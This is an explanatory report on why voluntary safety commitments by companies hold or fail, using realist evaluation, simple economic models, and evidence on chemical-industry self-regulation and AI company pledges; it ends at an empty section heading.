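# Why voluntary technology safety commitments held or failed: evidence from biotechnology, online platforms and AI companies

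## What a voluntary safety commitment is, and how to ask why it worked

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise by a company or a profession to take a safety measure that no law requires at the time. In 1974, a group of molecular biologists made one when they asked colleagues everywhere to hold off on certain gene-splicing experiments until someone had looked into the risks. Four online platforms made one in 2016, when they agreed with the European Commission on a code for handling hate speech reported by users. In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made pledges to the White House about testing and securing their most powerful models. Ee and O'Brien asked straight away, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, whether the pledges would help or hinder regulation.

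Voluntary safety commitments overlap with two other arrangements. Self-regulation means rules that an industry or profession writes for itself and applies to its own members. Under co-regulation, the law recognises an industry code and a public authority can act on breaches. The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003), since replaced, drew a similar distinction. It defined co-regulation as starting with a legislative act that set objectives and left recognised parties in the field to achieve them, and self-regulation as companies or associations adopting common guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves".

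The boundary is less sharp in practice. Even for self-regulation, the 2003 agreement said the Commission would consider proposing a law if companies failed to follow their own code, so breaking a code with no legal force could still lead to legislation. The 1974 pause was close to pure self-regulation. The hate speech code is harder to classify because a public authority helped write it.

Under Article 4a of the *Chapter II General Provisions for Audiovisual Media Services*, EU broadcasting law also requires national codes to have broad acceptance among the main stakeholders, clear objectives, regular independent monitoring, and enforcement with effective sanctions. This is a sensible checklist, but it is also a theory about what makes commitments hold, and that theory needs to be tested.

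### Realist evaluation

Realist evaluation is a method for testing theories of that sort. The British sociologists Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley set it out in their 1997 book *Realistic Evaluation*. They thought "does it work?" was a poor question to ask of almost any social programme, and in a shorter restatement, *Realist Evaluation* (2004), they replaced it with "What works for whom in what circumstances and in what respects, and how?"

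The method uses three terms, which are mechanism, context and outcome. A mechanism is the change in people's reasons or resources through which a programme alters what they do. Pawson and Tilley's example is a primary school breakfast club, which might improve lessons by feeding hungry children, by getting them off the street before school, or by giving parents and teachers a chance to talk. Each of these is a different mechanism, and a school that wants to copy the club needs to know which of them matters. Context means the conditions that determine whether a mechanism operates. A prison course may teach a trade well and still change nothing if no employer will hire former prisoners. The outcome is the whole pattern of results, wanted and unwanted, which Pawson and Tilley expect to be uneven.

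Their favourite example is closed-circuit cameras in car parks. A camera does not physically stop a thief, so it can affect crime only through how people respond to it. Tilley (1993), in *Understanding Car Parks, Crime and CCTV*, listed nine ways this might happen and compared them with police figures from six English towns and cities. Five of the nine show how the reasoning works.

| How cameras might cut car crime | What should then happen | What Tilley found |
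|---|---|---|
| Arrests take thieves out of circulation | Enough arrests to account for the fall | Lewisham: 24 recorded crimes fell to 6 between matching periods of 1990 and 1991, and the cameras led to no arrests |
| Operators send guards to the spot | Crime falls only where guards are close by | Bradford: thefts from cars fell by 68% with no guards conveniently at hand |
| More drivers use the car park, and passers-by put thieves off | A large rise in use, and less crime at busy times | Hull: thefts of cars fell from 27 to 3, while daytime use rose by about 9% |
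| Signs remind drivers to lock up | Less crime at all hours, and in the cameras' blind spots too | Wolverhampton: crime fell before 8 p.m. and rose slightly afterwards |
| Thieves fear that the camera will catch them | Less crime where and when they believe it is watching, and a fading effect if few get caught | Wolverhampton: the same pattern by hour; Hartlepool: the advantage of covered car parks shrank with time |

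The clearest figures come from Wolverhampton, where a single camera at a leisure centre faced the parked cars during the day and turned to the roof after closing time, because burglars had been getting in that way. In the months for which Tilley had times of day, car crimes before 8 p.m. fell from 17 to 5 and later ones rose from 5 to 8. Drivers prompted by the signs to lock their cars would do so in the evening too, so thieves' fear of the camera explains the pattern better. The numbers are tiny, though, and visits to the centre fell by 28% over the same year. Bradford also repainted its car park and improved the lighting, so the effect of its cameras is hard to isolate. In Lewisham, Tilley could not tell whether thieves had been deterred or drivers had become more careful, and in Hull he could not say which mechanism was responsible. He was fairly confident that it was not arrests, which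 matters to a council deciding whether to pay for sharper pictures.

Context matters just as much. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, reports that cameras cut crime by 37% in car parks across eight studies, but by only 12% in residential areas across sixteen. Results elsewhere were more mixed.

"Naming and shaming" is a closer parallel to company promises. Pawson and Tilley report a review of five schemes that publicised the car models stolen most often, households that had not paid a local tax, released sex offenders, hospital death rates and factories' toxic emissions. The car list worked best. Its 1992 edition rated seven ranges of car as high risk, and Ford, which made six of them, quickly overhauled its security. Pawson and Tilley point to five conditions that came together: Ford had a reputation to protect, it stood to lose sales, the press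 took up the story, buyers could choose another make, and the list came from the Home Office, which people trusted as a watchdog. The other schemes met one or two of these conditions at most, and some of the people they named ignored the publicity or even enjoyed it. Because the five conditions come largely from one success, they are a hypothesis, as Pawson and Tilley present them, but one that can be tested on AI companies.

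### Four outcomes, and the gaps between them

"Did the commitment work?" can mean four things: whether companies joined, whether they did what they promised, whether the harm went down, and whether they kept the promise once doing so meant giving something up. Pawson and Tilley divide the question similarly for a scheme that hands out free smoke alarms. They would check how many households installed the alarm and how many maintained it over the years, rather than wait for fire deaths to change.

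Evidence of one outcome does not establish the next. A company may sign a commitment without a plan or budget for keeping it. A company that does keep it may still reduce no harm, because it can test every product as agreed and then sell the dangerous ones, or because most of the danger comes from firms that never joined. Years of keeping a promise while it was easy are weak evidence that the company will keep it when doing so would mean losing a market to a rival. A good safety record also does not show that companies kept their promises, since harm can fall for unrelated reasons.

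### Why cause is hard to establish

Companies choose whether to sign a safety commitment. A firm that already takes precautions gives up little by promising to take them, so signatories may look safer than other firms even if signing changed nothing. This is called a selection effect, because the difference existed before anyone signed. Selection can also make signatories look less safe, if firms with poor records sign because they have more need to improve their reputations.

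The usual remedy is to compare signatories with non-signatories before and after the promise. Pawson and Tilley describe one such comparison in a police district of Charlotte, North Carolina, where thieves were stealing appliances from newly built houses. The police asked builders to wait until buyers moved in before installing plug-in appliances. Twelve builders joined and 47 did not. Thefts of those appliances fell from 4.0 to 1.6 per hundred houses among the builders who joined, and from 4.1 to 1.8 among those who did not, so the 60% drop among joiners is not enough to show that the scheme worked.

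Pawson and Tilley think the benefit spread because thieves who found less to steal in the district lost interest in all of its building sites. Such thefts rose slightly in the rest of the city, which fits that explanation, though something else may have changed in the district that year. Either way, a comparison group can mislead, because spillover to non-members can hide a promise's effect and selection can make a useless promise look effective.

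Often there is no comparison group. When seven leading AI companies signed the same White House pledges on the same day, few similar companies were left to compare them with. Vague wording also makes a pledge hard to assess, because nobody can count breaches of a promise that has no clear content. The companies pledged to release model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) "only when intended", and Ee and O'Brien noted that the pledges didn't detail how a company should decide. It is hard to see what would breach such a promise except a theft or an accident.

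Missing data on harm are another obstacle. The British government warns in its *Supplementary Guide* to realist evaluation, updated in 2025, that the method may not suit a case with no outcome data. Researchers can count the hateful posts a platform leaves up, but not the epidemics or AI disasters a promise prevented, so much of the evidence in biotechnology and AI will show only whether companies did as they said.

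### Critics and defenders

One objection to realist evaluation is that it explains results by mechanisms nobody can observe. In *Can “realist” randomised controlled trials be genuinely realist?*, Van Belle, Wong and colleagues (2016) agree that mechanisms are latent and invisible. They reply that researchers can still support or refute a theory by looking for indicators, which are partial signs that a mechanism is or is not present. In the car parks, arrest counts were an indicator. For a company, the indicator might be a launch that managers postponed, or minutes showing what worried them when they did so.

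A more damaging criticism is that an evaluator can always find an explanation to fit the results once they are known. Pawson and Tilley give an example from a study of a higher education course in Canadian prisons. Among one group of serious offenders, the share who stayed out of prison exceeded the statistical forecast by 26 percentage points for those aged 16 to 21 and by 42 points for those over 35, while men in their twenties did no better than forecast. The study suggested that the course sheltered the youngest from prison culture, offered the oldest a last chance, and could not reach men who took pride in their criminal status. These explanations are plausible, but an evaluator could also have found a plausible explanation if the men in their twenties had gained most. Pawson and Tilley call the explanations hypotheses in development, and add that the study went on to test them with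 further comparisons and interviews.

Their general answer is to look for a result that rival explanations predict differently, as with the arrests. They admit that this testing could go on indefinitely, since ruling out two explanations leaves a third and a fourth, and they advise evaluators to test the rivals that matter for the next decision as far as they can. Porter (2015), in *The uncritical realism of realist evaluation*, faults Pawson for leaving evaluators' values unstated and for underplaying people's capacity to choose. On testing, though, Porter sides with Pawson against the philosopher Roy Bhaskar, who held that social science can never run a decisive test.

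The best way to answer the charge of hindsight is to make a prediction that could fail. In *Are realist randomised controlled trials possible?*, Warren, Melendez-Torres and Bonell (2022) looked back on a three-year trial of an anti-bullying programme that assigned secondary schools at random. The researchers had written down their theory beforehand. They expected poorer pupils to benefit most, but found no such difference. They also expected the programme to reduce bullying by changing the schools' organisation and climate. Bullying did fall, but across all the schools together they found no sign that these changes were the reason. After conducting interviews, they predicted more narrowly that the programme would work through pupils' sense of belonging, but only in schools that already had good leadership, little bullying and an inclusive ethos. The trial's figures supported this prediction.

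Van Belle and colleagues had objected to the plan for such trials, arguing that the statistics reduce a mechanism to a variable and can handle only a few simple combinations at a time. The successful prediction also grew out of interviews in the same trial, so it needs to be tested in a second set of schools. Still, two of the theory's predictions failed publicly, which could not have happened if the method could explain any result. No one will randomly assign AI companies to make commitments, so the nearest equivalent is Tilley's procedure of asking what each mechanism would rule out and then checking.

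### Three candidate mechanisms

Three mechanisms recur in explanations of why a company would keep a promise that no court enforces, and economists have formally modeled how they might work.

Reputational cost is what a company loses with customers, staff, investors or the public when they see it break a promise. The Ford case suggests that companies face this cost only when the failure is visible and customers can easily go elsewhere.

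Peer monitoring means that companies check one another, or set up a joint body to do it. One body that might do this in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched five days after the White House announcement.

A government backstop is a law, a funding condition or a credible threat of law that takes over if the voluntary promise fails. It could work even if no official ever used it, as long as companies believed the threat.

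## Theory: why a company would keep a promise that nobody can enforce

A company deciding whether to keep a safety promise can weigh the cost of keeping it against what it would expect to lose by breaking it. In the simplest case, it keeps the promise if

c < pL + qG

Keeping the promise costs the company c. If it breaks the promise, outsiders have a chance p of noticing, and the company would then lose L through damage to its own reputation. A breach would also raise the chance of regulation by q, and regulation would cost the company G. The inequality and the numbers below are only illustrative, with c at 10, L at 20 and G at 60 (in millions of dollars, say).

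| Chance that outsiders notice (p) | Rise in the chance of regulation (q) | Expected loss from a breach (pL + qG) | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Breaks the promise |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 + 3 = 11 | Keeps it |
| 0.4 | 0 | 8 + 0 = 8 | Breaks it |

The first two cases differ only in how likely outsiders are to notice a broken promise. With these numbers, the company keeps its promise once p passes 0.35. In the third case, a law is coming whatever the company does. Regulation will cost it 60 either way, so the law gives it no reason to keep its promise in the meantime. The same is true if no law could ever pass. A threat of regulation therefore works best on a company that believes its own conduct could affect whether a law passes. Online platforms in Europe became slower at reviewing reported hate speech after 2020, while binding EU rules were on their way,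 perhaps partly because they expected the rules whatever they did.

If keeping the promise would mean losing a market, and c rises to 30, the company breaks the promise even when outsiders are certain to notice, because it can expect to lose at most 23 by breaking it.

In practice, p and q tend to move together because legislators rarely react to a breach that nobody has noticed, so making breaches visible may raise both. L is also hard to estimate for safety promises. *The Dark Side of Reputation* gives the standard account from commerce, in which traders act honestly because a bad name would lose them future business. This account works best when the person who gets hurt is also the customer. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, gives the example of a factory that pollutes a river and damages the fisheries downstream. The fisheries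 may buy nothing from the factory, so a bad name would hurt it only if other people acted on the victims' behalf, for instance by boycotting it, suing it or refusing to work there.

Companies also act on motives other than money. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) draws on years of interviews with executives and visits to mines, drug companies and nursing homes. Executives whose companies had been through a scandal cared deeply about their reputation, although serious financial damage was uncommon. Nursing homes often agreed to costly changes in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. Braithwaite didn't believe everything managers told him about their sense of duty, but some of them acted on it when nobody would have punished them for ignoring it. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that if self-interest expands to cover every motive, including altruism, it no longer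 explains anything. For that reason, it seems better to leave conscience out of the inequality and expect it to predict too many broken promises wherever staff believe in the measure.

### Shared reputation and free riding

Outsiders often can't tell an industry's careful companies from its careless ones, so much of what each company stands to lose is a reputation it shares with the others. After gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, shares in other chemical companies fell too. Lenox distinguishes between outsiders' ability to judge how well a company performs and their ability to tell it apart from its competitors. If they have both, they can punish the worst companies and reward the best, which gives each company its own reason to take care. If they have neither, they tend to go after whichever company is large and visible.

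A careful company could try to escape its industry's shared reputation by publishing its own safety data. Lenox doubts that this helps much, because outsiders have nothing to compare the data with and critics may find more to attack. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, treat the shared reputation as a commons that any one company can ruin, and argue that companies set up a self-regulatory body to protect it.

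A commons also invites free riding, which *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs* (Delmas and Keller, 2005) describes as one firm benefiting from what another does without sharing the burden. In the worked example, whether companies free ride depends on how many there are. Suppose that n equal companies have made the same promise, that the chance of regulation would rise by 0.5 if they all broke it, and that each contributes an equal share of that rise. Then q is 0.5/n, and at p = 0.2 each company expects to lose 4 + 30/n from a breach. With four companies the expected loss is 11.5, which is more than the cost of 10 to keep the promise, so each keeps it. With ten the expected loss is 7, so each breaks it. All ten would be better off if they all kept it, since each would spend 10 to avoid an expected regulatory cost of 30.

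Equal shares are a simplifying assumption. If one disaster is enough to bring in a law, q is large for every company until one of them fails, and then close to zero for the others. Companies in such an industry could keep their promises for years and then abandon them quickly.

Peer monitoring is the obvious remedy, but modern companies can do little to punish each other. *Sustaining Group Reputation* points out that a group can protect its reputation in two ways that an individual can't, by sharing information about its members and by punishing them. Lenox gives examples of punishment. In parts of New England, lobster fishers cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfished, and the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean ostracised members who broke their commercial code. The law forbids companies to destroy a rival's property, antitrust rules stop them from organising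 a boycott, and even fines may worry the competition authorities. A member that dislikes its punishment can also leave the group.

Andrew King of Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business concludes, in the school's article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. If King is right, peer monitoring is weak by itself. Companies may be well placed to spot one another's breaches, but somebody else usually has to impose consequences.

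### Doing just enough to prevent a law

The threat of regulation can also determine how much a company promises. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled this as a contest between an industry and campaigners who want it regulated. The campaigners have to pay to organise before they can lobby, and the companies move first. The companies can voluntarily cut pollution until a law would add too little to justify the cost of a campaign.

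Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would bring the campaigners benefits worth 20 if the companies did nothing, and that organising would cost them 8. If the companies voluntarily provide benefits worth 12, a law would add only 8, so the campaigners have no reason to campaign for one. The companies stop there, although the campaigners would have liked the full 20. If organising cost only 3, the companies would have to provide 17. If it cost more than 20, the companies could do nothing and still face no campaign.

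The public need not lose when companies do just enough to prevent stricter rules. In the example, the campaigners end up with 12 either way, since a law worth 20 would have cost them 8 to win. The companies avoid a political fight and choose their own methods. Lyon, one of the model's three authors, defended this strategy on similar grounds in the magazine article *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003). If the voluntary measures fall short, citizens can still use the political resources they saved to press for a law.

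This defence works only if campaigners can see what the companies have done. If they stop campaigning in return for a promise that the companies then quietly neglect, they get neither the promised measures nor the law. They may also find it harder to organise again after the public has lost interest.

The model best fits an industry that acts together. A single company may instead want a law that hurts its rivals more than itself. Lyon's example is DuPont, the world's leading producer of CFCs, refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. In 1987 an international agreement, the Montreal Protocol, called for a 50% cut in production by 1999. In 1988 DuPont volunteered to stop production completely by the same deadline, and in 1990 governments tightened the agreement to a full phase-out by 2000. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins, and DuPont was ahead in developing substitutes,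 so it gained more than anyone from the tighter rules. Its promise had shown governments that a phase-out was affordable. For such a company, q and G are both negative, because breaking the promise would make the law less likely and the company wants the law. Their product is still positive, so DuPont had a good reason to keep its word, but a very different reason from that of an industry trying to keep regulators away.

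Lyon also separates industry schemes from government-sponsored voluntary programmes. Industry schemes tend to appear when there is a serious threat of regulation, and government programmes when there isn't. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax, dropped it after fierce opposition, and announced a set of voluntary climate programmes later that year. Companies that expect a gentle programme to follow a defeated bill have more reason to fight the bill. A government-sponsored pledge may therefore be a sign that the threat of regulation is weak, at least at the time.

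### How a scheme survives free riders

Plenty of schemes with many members last for decades. They ought to collapse if every company gains from the industry's good name whether it contributes or not, and researchers have offered two main explanations for why they survive.

Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, answer that members get something that outsiders don't. They build on the economic theory of clubs, which concerns goods, such as golf courses, that many people can use at once but whose owner can exclude anyone who hasn't paid. In a certification scheme, the good is the label, which any number of members can display but outsiders can't. In return, members mainly have to take the measures that the scheme requires. A label can also be more believable than a company's own promise, because a company can change its own policy more easily than a scheme's rules.

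The label has to justify the effort of earning it, which creates a conflict between strict standards and a large membership. Strict standards make the label more impressive but deter companies from joining. The label becomes better known as more companies join, but if every company in the industry has it, it no longer identifies the good ones. Some schemes award grades, as the American green building scheme LEED does with silver, gold and platinum certificates. Nash found in *Government Clubs* that among voluntary programmes run by governments, those offering companies the most relief from regulation tended to have the fewest members, and attributed this to how agencies design the programmes.

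A club also has to deal with members who use the label without doing the work it requires. Potoski and Prakash list three remedies, which they call swords: outside audits, publication of results, and sanctions. In terms of the inequality, the label adds to L because a company that breaks its promise can lose it. Without audits or publication, however, p may be close to zero, and then even a valuable label gives little reason to comply. Potoski and Prakash add that some companies fail because they lack the staff or knowledge to do what they promised, and sanctions won't fix that. A scheme's sponsors can also cheat, by quietly relaxing the standards once the label is known for strictness and benefiting from that reputation for some time.

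ISO 14001, an international standard for how organisations manage their effects on the environment, is the best-known club of this kind. By 2010 about 250,000 facilities in 155 countries had joined. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, an earlier study of about 3,700 American facilities, Potoski and Prakash found that joining improved a facility's compliance with government regulations. This is encouraging, but inspectors enforce those regulations, so compliance with them is easier to explain than keeping a promise that nobody enforces.

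The other explanation is that companies take part in self-regulation to preserve an institution that helps the whole industry, even without a private reward. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (Lenox, 2006) compared this with the explanation that companies take part for a benefit that only participants get. Ten years of data from the chemical industry fitted the industry-wide explanation.

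In his earlier paper, Lenox cites a model by Segerson and Dawson in which some companies stay in a voluntary scheme because they fear it would fail if they left. Suppose that ten companies face a law costing each of them 60, which will pass unless at least six of them take a measure costing 10. If exactly six do so, none of the six wants to leave, because leaving would save 10 and cost 60. The other four avoid the law without paying anything, but the six are still better off than they would be under it. Companies with the most to lose from regulation are the most likely to contribute, and the arrangement could collapse if one of them changes its mind.

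Even companies that join a scheme may not contribute to it. Lenox divides companies into leaders, which join and do the work; laggards, which join and don't; loners, which do the work without joining; and free riders, which do neither. Laggards are the most troublesome for anyone evaluating a scheme. A company with a poor record may join to improve its reputation, and also because following an industry code would help it argue in court that it wasn't negligent. Once it has that protection, it may take less care. A scheme that doesn't screen or check its members could therefore attract the worst companies in the industry and make their conduct worse.

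### The enforcement pyramid

Most of these accounts treat regulation as something that either happens or doesn't, but Ayres and Braithwaite thought that a government gets more out of self-regulation if it can respond in steps. They drew the steps as a pyramid, widest at the bottom, where officials should do most of their work. In their example for a single company, the steps are persuasion, a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, temporary closure, and finally permanent loss of the company's licence. A second pyramid, for whole industries, starts with self-regulation. The next step is "enforced self-regulation", in which companies write their own rules and a public authority approves them and can enforce them. Above that are ordinary government rules with punishment at officials' discretion, and then rules with automatic punishment.

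The steps matter because companies doubt that a regulator will use a drastic penalty. A broadcasting regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, and the station knows this. The worked example gives the same result. A breach that raises the chance of a ruinous law costing 600 by 0.001 adds only 0.6 to the company's expected loss. A breach that raises the chance of a mild rule costing 25 by 0.3 adds 7.5, which is enough to make the company keep its promise even when p is only 0.2. Ayres and Braithwaite still want a severe penalty at the top, because they expect it to make companies more willing to settle at the lower steps.

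They recommend starting with persuasion, punishing only companies that exploit it, and forgiving those companies once they comply. Punishing first is expensive, and it insults managers who were going to comply anyway. Chester Bowles, who worked in the US price control office during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey too, but only if the threat to punish the dishonest 5% was credible. This is one administrator's impression, but if it is roughly right for safety promises, a government's response to the first open breach will influence many companies besides the one that committed it.

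The book itself offers little evidence for the pyramid. It draws on earlier research on 96 Australian regulatory agencies, in which Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky identified a group of "benign big guns", agencies with enormous powers that they hardly ever used. One was the Reserve Bank, which could take over other banks. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that the data couldn't show which agencies were most effective, so those that rarely used their powers may have been persuasive or merely timid. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* rejects the big gun as a general theory of how to regulate social action, citing evidence that nonviolent resistance to governments succeeds twice as often as armed struggle. Armed struggle is very different from fines and licences, so the objection does little to weaken the narrower claim about companies.

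When a company makes a promise in an area where no regulator has any powers, the pyramid has a bottom and perhaps a distant top, a new law, with nothing in between. Companies in that position can reasonably treat the threat much as the television station does.

### Policies adopted for display

The models so far assume that a company decides whether to keep its promise. Sociologists have described how a company might break one without anybody deciding to. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations adopt many policies, departments and procedures because society regards them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. Having them makes an organisation look responsible and helps it attract money and support. But the official rules often get in the way of the daily work, so the organisation keeps the rules while working differently in practice,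 which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

They describe several ways this happens. Goals become vague. Managers leave the work to professionals and don't look closely at how they do it. Nobody collects data on results. Hospitals, for example, count the patients they treat rather than the ones they cure. Inspections turn into ceremonies. Organisations in the same field end up with similar policies on paper and very different practices. This is easiest where outsiders struggle to judge the product. A buyer can inspect a car and sue over a bad one, but a school's graduates are much harder to evaluate.

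Meyer and Rowan don't regard this as fraud. People inside and outside the organisation assume that everyone is acting in good faith, and committed staff often make things work informally. A company might therefore ignore its written safety procedure and still be fairly safe because its engineers are conscientious, though it could also follow the procedure exactly and be dangerous.

The economists and the sociologists disagree most about audits. In the inequality, an audit raises p and makes a breach worse for the company. Meyer and Rowan would expect the company to turn the audit into another ceremony, in which the auditor confirms that a safety policy exists, that someone is in charge of it and that staff have been trained, but doesn't check whether the policy ever changed a decision. Both could be right about different audits, depending on what the auditors examine and who pays them.

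The display account is weak because it can explain too much. Even when a company follows its policy, one can say it does so for display. To be testable, the account has to rule something out, such as a company giving up a profitable product because its policy required it, when no outsider would have known.

### Predictions

Researchers have proposed that companies voluntarily cut pollution for reasons such as discouraging campaigners from lobbying, raising rivals' costs, avoiding lawsuits and boycotts, and attracting fewer inspections (Innes and Sam, 2008). Knowing that a company kept its promise does not show which of these motives it had. Changes in compliance over time are more informative, because the theories make different predictions about when compliance rises or falls.

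1. Companies keep promises more reliably when outsiders can see a breach. It would count against this if they kept visible and invisible promises equally often, or if their conduct stayed the same after outsiders began or stopped checking.
2. Companies do about as much as it takes to prevent a law, and ease off once the threat fades or the law becomes certain. The observation against it would be steady or rising effort after either change. Preparation for a law that is about to take effect could look like this, so the timing and the particular measures matter.
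3. When companies share a reputation, the large and exposed ones carry the scheme and the obscure ones free ride. If small, little-known companies joined and complied as often as the large ones, with no customer or funder insisting on it, the theory would be in trouble.
4. Schemes with outside audits, published results and real sanctions change their members' behaviour, and schemes without them attract laggards. A scheme with none of the three whose members improved faster than similar non-members would be evidence against this.
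5. A government backstop works better when officials have several believable steps available than when their only option is a drastic one. The contrary finding would be that companies facing only a remote and severe law kept costly promises as well as companies facing graduated penalties.
6. Where safety is hard to measure, companies adopt similar policies for display while their practices differ widely. This would be wrong if what companies did closely followed what they had written, including when it cost them a sale or a launch and nobody outside was checking.

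## Comparisons from older hazardous industries: chemical plants and nuclear power

Biotechnology, online platforms and AI offer few chances to test such predictions, but two older industries have better records. American factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals every year since 1987, so economists can check whether chemical companies that promised to pollute less did so. Nuclear power allows no such comparison, but the regulator's files contain letters between the operator of one badly run plant and the industry body that inspected it. The letters show how managers reacted to their peers' criticism over more than three years.

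Both industries started their schemes after a disaster. American chemical makers created Responsible Care after Bhopal, and nuclear plant owners created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania.

### Responsible Care and pollution

The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted the Responsible Care programme in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. During the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. According to Lenox, the association also said it adopted the programme to avoid costly government intervention.

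The scheme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as pollution, process safety and emergency planning. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains that the codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no targets for cutting emissions. A company could satisfy the pollution code by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke the membership of a persistent offender, but it had never done so.

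Members might still have improved without the threat of punishment. The association held thousands of meetings a year, where careful companies could embarrass careless ones, share useful methods or gradually change what their colleagues considered normal. King and Lenox asked whether these informal pressures were stronger than the temptation to free ride.

The study covered the 246 chemicals that appeared in the federal register of toxic releases every year from 1987 to 1996, weighted by toxicity so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. The sample included 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

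Big plants release more than small ones, and some chemicals are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore used each plant's number of employees and branch of the industry to estimate its normal releases, then scored the plant by how far its actual releases were above or below that estimate. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size. They recalculated normal releases every year, so a company could improve its score only by cleaning up faster than similar companies.

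Large companies, well-known companies and those that mainly made chemicals were more likely to join, which fits the theory that the most exposed companies sustain a voluntary scheme. But companies with dirtier plants than normal were also more likely to join, and after joining, members did not improve relative to non-members.

| How much faster members improved per year, 1990–1996 | Measured by company | Measured by plant |
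|---|---|---|
| Compared with non-members of similar size, visibility and past emissions | −0.045 | −0.021 |
| Also allowing for every lasting difference between companies or plants | −0.070 (could be chance) | −0.009 (could be chance) |

The minus signs mean that members improved more slowly. The annual gap is modest. At 0.045 a year, it would take six years to reach a third of the standard deviation of companies' scores (a measure of how widely they vary), which was 0.80. The estimates in the second row are less certain because they depend on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the scheme slowed members' improvement, but more confident that it didn't speed it up.

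They also compared the years before and after Responsible Care began. At the company level, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rate rose by less than 2. At the plant level, the increases were about 13 points for non-members and 6 for members. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so the total alone could have made Responsible Care look like a great success.

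The scheme may have worked mainly on companies outside it, by drawing campaigners' attention to them. This spillover would make members look worse by comparison, much as it may have hidden the benefit of the builders' scheme in Charlotte. Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more carefully than other companies in 1990. They would then have looked dirtier than they were, and may have had fewer easy improvements left to make. King and Lenox could not rule out such unobserved differences, and their main model explained less than 7% of the variation in companies' improvement.

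They attributed the result to opportunism. Without sanctions, poor performers could join for the protection of membership and then do little. They proposed that a scheme needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who know enough to judge each company. This is a reasonable inference, but no company in the scheme faced sanctions, so the study could not test whether they would have changed the result.

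### Correcting for who joined

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to deal with selection by looking for reasons to join Responsible Care that had nothing to do with pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, if Dow Chemical were under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining would cost it less because it would have to do some of the work anyway. Joining would enrol all of Dow's plants, including one in Louisiana under no such pressure. If membership itself reduces pollution, the Louisiana plant should get cleaner too. The method fails if Dow's engineers apply what they learned in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant, which would then improve even if the scheme did nothing.

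In a working version of the study, which followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, a simple comparison showed members' plants releasing about 20% more toxic air pollution per employee than others. After the correction, the gap was 3 to 5% and could have been chance, so most of the original gap came from the kind of company that joined. The scheme's effect was probably between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase. In the final estimates, published in 2013 from a larger sample of 3,278 plants, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The estimated harm evidently depends on the sample and the method, but neither version showed an overall benefit.

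The working-paper version also looked for the minority of companies that some theorists expect to keep their commitments even though others free ride. It found that membership clearly reduced pollution at only about 1% of participating plants.

### The same scheme and accidents

Responsible Care did better on safety, according to *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). The economists combined data on 2,963 chemical plants with federal records of accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents a year per hundred plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But after correcting for the fact that companies chose whether to join, the economists estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per hundred plants, a 69% reduction.

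That figure is probably too high. It implies that members' plants would have had 4.3 accidents a year per hundred without the scheme, nearly four times the actual rate at other chemical plants. The result was also statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and there was no clear effect on fatal accidents alone. When the economists paired members' plants with similar plants outside the scheme, the estimated benefit fell to 0.66 accidents per hundred plants. This estimate is easier to believe, though pairing can't correct for unmeasured differences between the plants.

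If the benefit is real, the same companies followed one part of a code and neglected another. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in their presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, explain this by what each part cost. An explosion brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent some accidents just by being more attentive. Cutting toxic releases often means rebuilding a production process, and the law did not regulate several of the chemicals, so a company might spend a lot and save nothing. They suggest that Responsible Care worked by directing senior managers' attention to safety. Chief executives had to sign the annual reports, and those from leading companies pressed the others at quarterly regional meetings to follow the codes.

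Peer pressure of this sort may be enough when a company already has good reasons to take a measure but has neglected it. The pollution results give little reason to expect such pressure to work when the measure costs the company more than it saves.

### Did outside certification help?

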